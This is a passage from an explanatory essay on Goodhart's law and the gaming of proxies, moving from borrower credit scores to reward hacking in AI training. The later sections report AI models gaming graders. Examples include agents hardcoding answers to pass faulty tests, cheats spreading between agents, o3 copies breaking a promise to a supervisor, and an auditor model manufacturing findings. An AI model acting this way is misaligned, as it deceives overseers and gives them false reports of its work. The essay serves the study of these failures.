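The robust rule does best in both columns, but for income, banning the easier half of the features achieves 96% of its improvement. For intelligence, exclusion is slightly worse than ignoring gaming. The error for the hardest quarter is the same as that of paying everybody the average, so LASSO apparently selected none of those features. All the differences for intelligence are under 3 cents, because phone use hardly predicted it.

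The simulation may overstate the benefit of excluding features that seem easy to game. Both restricted income rules reward a type of long call with an estimated cost parameter of about 395,000, so the model predicts that people will not game it at all. The researchers' appendix describes this feature once as calls of at least 60 seconds and once as calls of at least an hour. If the app counted one-minute calls, borrowers who learned of the rule could surely make more of them. The high estimate may then reflect a badly explained offer or too little data instead of real difficulty. A lender that bans features with low cost estimates will tend to keep features that people can game but whose gaming the experiment didn't detect.

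For income, the robust rule beat exclusion by 1 cent in a test based on the robust rule's own cost model. That margin is too small to show that it would do better with real borrowers. The researchers did not test the exclusion rules on participants.

#### Simplicity, enforcement and missing costs

According to Kaur and colleagues, Sherri Rose found in 2016 that a health-payment formula with fewer variables can keep much of the predictive performance of a longer one. They add that a shorter formula might also reduce the incentive to upcode. Whether it does depends on which variables remain and on their weights. If a formula drops ten minor diagnoses and gives their weight to diabetes, insurers have more reason to look for diabetes.

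Excluding a feature also makes a rule easier to enforce, because auditors don't need to check it. Research on poverty scores therefore recommends choosing variables for how easily officials can verify them as well as for how well they predict. The models of shrinkage leave out the cost of these checks. If keeping a feature at a low weight would improve predictions only slightly, the saving on audits from dropping it could easily be worth more.

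If an agency must keep certain features for legal or political reasons, Kaur and colleagues suggest audits or stricter reporting requirements to make the most easily gamed features harder to game, closer to the level of the others. A single penalty λ then works better for all of them. The agency could also give each feature its own penalty, so that it can shrink only the suspect ones. A 2025 study by Camilo Arias, which Kaur and colleagues cite, does this for health payments in Colombia with a version of LASSO that accounts for how much each variable might distort insurers' behaviour. Separate penalties remove the main reason for dropping features in Kaur and colleagues' model, but the agency has to estimate or judge the risk for each feature.

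Many organisations have no such estimates. A lender without them can still judge that a feature is easy to game, that it can't be verified, and that it has a close substitute. Dropping the feature then reduces accuracy only slightly and removes a risk the lender can't measure. If there is no close substitute, reducing the feature's weight will often be better than dropping it. The lender can then vary that weight slightly between randomly chosen groups of applicants to find out how much people respond.

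## Goodhart's law and the gaming of proxies by AI systems

Choosing features that are hard to game protects a rule against gaming, but the rule can still go wrong when nobody games it. Goodhart's law covers both problems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

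The regressional variant occurs whenever a proxy tracks the goal imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The same happens to a lender when some of its highest-scoring applicants just had a busy week on the phone. Suppose creditworthiness has a variance of 1 and the score adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25, both normally distributed. Applicants who score 2.5 above average are then, on average, only 2 above average in creditworthiness. The lender can correct for this by multiplying every score by 0.8, but it still can't tell which applicants were lucky.

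The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, which changes the link between its readings and storm damage. A lender may have learned that people who make 50 calls a week repay more often than people who make five, but that is little evidence of how often someone who makes 2,000 will repay.

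In the causal variant, the person using the proxy breaks the relationship by acting on it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. If they build enough of them in one place, the windmills slow the wind and the model stops being accurate.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, other people manipulate the proxy to serve their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. If breeding a cobra had cost more than the reward, nobody would have done it for the money. The cost of gaming matters mainly in this variant, because a proxy can also mislead when nobody is responding to incentives. For example, a lender that knew every applicant's exact manipulation costs would still overrate those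 who had a lucky week.

Charles Goodhart later studied the adversarial variant in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models people who can change their features, at a cost, after a regulator has fitted its rule to clean data. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes Hennessy and Goodhart's work as an attempt to protect machine learning from Lucas's critique. Hennessy and Goodhart propose judging each candidate rule by the behaviour it would cause, which is also how the strategy-robust rules in Nairobi worked.

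### When optimising a proxy does harm

Even without gaming, choosing candidates by a proxy can be harmless, useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

They ask what happens to the goal, G, as someone keeps a smaller and smaller share of candidates, always those with the highest M. In most of their cases the error is independent of the goal, and the answer depends on how often the error and the goal take very large values. Such values are very rare under a bell curve but much more common under a power law, which statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution.

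| Goal | Error | As selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps rising |
| Limited range | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Limited range | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law, with the heavier tail | Power law | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |

Selecting too strongly on a proxy can lose the gains that milder selection brought. Suppose a recording error adds an enormous number of points to the score of one candidate in 1,000. If an employer picks the top 10% of scores, about 99% of those chosen earned their place. If it picks only the top 0.1%, everyone chosen has a recording error, and their average quality is the same as everyone else's. The employer then does no better and no worse than if it had chosen at random.

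El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be when the error has a heavy tail. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about half the candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the error instead follows a bell curve, their formula implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until selection is as strict as about one in 50 billion.

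When the error depends on the goal, stricter selection can make the expected goal value worse without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens because the worst candidates have the most erratic scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a related case, where candidates with a low goal value tend to have large errors. With one choice of numbers, raising the required score tenfold cuts the expected goal value to about a hundredth of what it was. In their example, the goal value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a heavier tail isn't always worse.

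They also find that dependence between the goal and the error does no harm when the two follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates shrinks towards zero, but the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A lender may likewise find that its score barely predicts repayment among the borrowers it accepted. That alone is no reason to drop the score, which may still have selected those borrowers well.

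Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that these models don't include adversaries, but gaming can produce the dangerous kind of error. Suppose one applicant in 200 games a score well enough to reach the very top. Gamers then make up only 1% of accepted applicants if a lender accepts the top half, but 50% if it accepts the top 1%. A feature with a high typical cost of gaming can therefore still be unsafe for strict selection, because safety at the top depends on how easily the best gamers can change the feature.

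El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a simulation to show how a small mistake about people's behaviour can have a similar effect. A designer chose among 100,000 settings for a system that recommends content, using a proxy that underestimated how far recommendations would change users' tastes. The proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8 across the settings. The setting with the best proxy score scored 986 on the true goal, while another setting would have scored 56,539. The model is deliberately simple, and they don't offer it as strong evidence about real systems.

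### A penalty that works like a manipulation cost

AI developers optimise proxies when they train models by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be another model trained to predict human judgements, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. The grader's score, called the reward, is a proxy for what the developers want.

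To keep the model from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty for distance from its starting behaviour, so that training maximises

reward − λ · KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance. For each answer, the trained model's probability of giving it is divided by the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's answers. If the starting model gave each of two answers half the time and the trained model always gives the first, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

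A person who games a rule maximises the value of the decision minus the manipulation cost, and in a simple case the two problems have the same mathematics. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the grader adds β to the reward for each extra word. Moving the average length by d words, with the spread unchanged, gives a divergence of d²/(2σ²). The penalty is then

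½ · (λ/σ²) · d²

This is the quadratic cost from earlier, with c = λ/σ², so the best response is again d = β/c. If σ is 50 words, β is 0.01 and λ is 0.5, answers become 50 words longer. The reward rises by 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25.

In this case, the penalty for moving any feature by one standard deviation is λ/2, so it can't be higher for length even though length is easy to game. Ridge regression has a similar limitation in Kaur and colleagues' model, where one λ has to fit every feature.

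#### What happened as distance grew

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a language model's scores change as optimisation moves it further from its initial version. They couldn't ask people to judge every answer, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

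One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest, which is called best-of-n. If d now stands for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score from best-of-n closely followed

gain = d · (a − b · d)

Here a reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and b reflects how quickly over-optimisation sets in. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The formula that fitted reinforcement learning had log d in place of the last d.

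Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score there. In these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping training early, because it limited how far the model moved without steering it towards better answers. The exact curves are a poor guide to current systems, since the models are old and the gold standard was itself a model.

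Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso identified a more basic weakness in 2024. As Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise it, when rewards have a heavy tail, a model can always reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a small KL penalty and a low true reward. Suppose the starting model gives a faulty answer once in a million times, and the grader mistakenly awards it 1,000 points. A model that gives this answer 1% of the time gains about 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the starting model. If an even rarer faulty answer, given once in a trillion times, earns a million points, a model that gives it 0.1% of the time gains 1,000 points on average with a divergence of 0.02. The second gain is a hundred times larger despite the smaller divergence, and in both cases at least 99% of answers are no better than before.

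#### Where the parallel fails

A lender has to estimate a borrower's manipulation cost, whereas an AI developer can freely choose the penalty weight λ. But the developer doesn't know how much of the resulting change in behaviour will be gaming, because the penalty is the same for a better answer and a deceptive one that are equally far from the starting behaviour. For a person, improving and gaming can have very different costs.

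The penalty on the model also applies only during training, whereas a borrower has to pay for extra calls every week. If the model has learned a trick in training, it can keep using it after release without further penalty.

The definition of gaming is also harder to apply to AI systems. A borrower's income does not depend on how many calls they make, so a lender can hold it fixed when measuring gaming. But training that changes a model's answer can also change the answer's quality, so a higher reward may reflect gaming, improvement or both. Separating them requires an independent measure of quality, which is why Gao and colleagues needed a gold model.

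### What makes gaming more likely in AI systems

A model can learn to game a proxy without any concept of a grader, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. But some models do seem to respond to their beliefs about the grader, which makes them more like borrowers who have heard what a lender rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this in saved copies from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training.

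Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
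|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Like the Nairobi experiment, the method changes what seems to earn a reward and records how much behaviour changes. In 14 coding evaluations, sensitivity to the grader tended to rise during training, more strongly in some than in others, while sensitivity to other authorities, such as users, changed comparatively little. This suggests that the growing gap isn't simply due to later copies absorbing the documents better.

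Training on reward hacking, meaning passing a check by exploiting its flaws, had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. But the growth seen in o3 may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

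Variety in training may be part of the explanation. A trick that works in one kind of task earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help in every task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to show that enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end, even when it is very unlikely at the start. If real models behave the same way, this is a problem for developers, who usually add variety to correct a model that has learned a narrow trick. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test arguments of this kind.

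Whether a model games its reward also depends on how the reward is designed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with deliberate flaws, such as a proxy metric or a score that the model could tamper with, and reports that models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, had the same problem when training an auditor model to find hidden bad behaviour in other models. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established.

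Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target proved more robust. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing to hide, which kept false alarms rare by penalizing indiscriminate alarms.

#### Seeing another agent's cheat accepted

Gaming can also spread between AI agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer whenever it recognised the test's input.

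Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents shared a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat. This comparison overstates the effect of the teammate's example, because agents in teams were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents who were told this and saw no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated. The table comes from an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

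| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

An agent that sees a teammate's cheat learns a method and also gets a sign that the method is allowed. Vaid separated the two by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied it much more often when it was marked as accepted than when it was marked as rejected or had no verdict. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore mattered, but so did the method, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had considered the cheat and almost always rejected it.

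Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the shared record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if it listed the cheat as accepted. A company that runs teams of agents would therefore do better to check work before it enters a shared record than to correct the record later.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time otherwise.

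In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating occurred on only one of Vaid's two problems. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The tasks also could not be passed honestly, whereas in ordinary work an agent can often raise its score by writing better code, so these rates probably overstate how often the same agents would cheat in ordinary work.

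### Attempts, compute and distance as measures of cost

For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a manipulation cost might be the number of attempts needed to find a way to game the proxy, the computing power those attempts use, or how far the system's behaviour must shift from where it started.

Gao and colleagues used distance in this way when they plotted quality against KL divergence. For best-of-n, attempts can be converted into distance, because choosing the best of n answers gives a divergence of about

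ln n − (n − 1)/n

With best-of-n sampling, 16 attempts give a divergence of 1.8, and 1,000 attempts give 5.9. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved a model much further than best-of-n for a similar gain in quality, so the same distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Distance can also be misleadingly small or large for a dangerous trick, because it depends on how unusual an answer is and not on how much harm it does.

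The number of attempts needed to produce a cheat is easier to interpret. If 7% of attempts produce a cheat, the first cheat takes about 14 attempts on average. At 94%, it takes about one. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no cheats in 84 attempts. If those attempts were independent, this suggests a rate below about 3.5%, or at least 28 attempts per cheat. They were not fully independent, because Vaid reused each problem several times.

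Multiplying the expected number of attempts by the price of each gives the expected cost of a cheat in money. At 10 cents an attempt, that cost would fall from about $1.40 for an agent working alone to 11 cents for one that had seen an accepted cheat. These figures would go out of date as computing became cheaper or models improved, much as the cost of a tailored application letter did.

The difficulty of finding a trick by trial and error offers less protection during training than it does against people. Suppose a trick has a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in any attempt. A training run with three million attempts has about a 95% chance of finding it at least once, and the algorithm can then make it common. When a borrower discovers a trick, it becomes easier for other borrowers only if they hear about it.

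Counting attempts also mixes ability with willingness, as comparing job applicants' personality scores does. The drop from 14 attempts to one can't be due only to the difficulty of writing the cheat, since changing the label on the same cheat changed how often agents copied it. Researchers could separate the two the way psychologists do when they study faking, by telling one group of agents to pass the test by any means and giving another group the ordinary instructions. The number of attempts the first group needed would measure how hard the test is to game, and the difference between the groups would show how many attempts the agents' reluctance to cheat adds.
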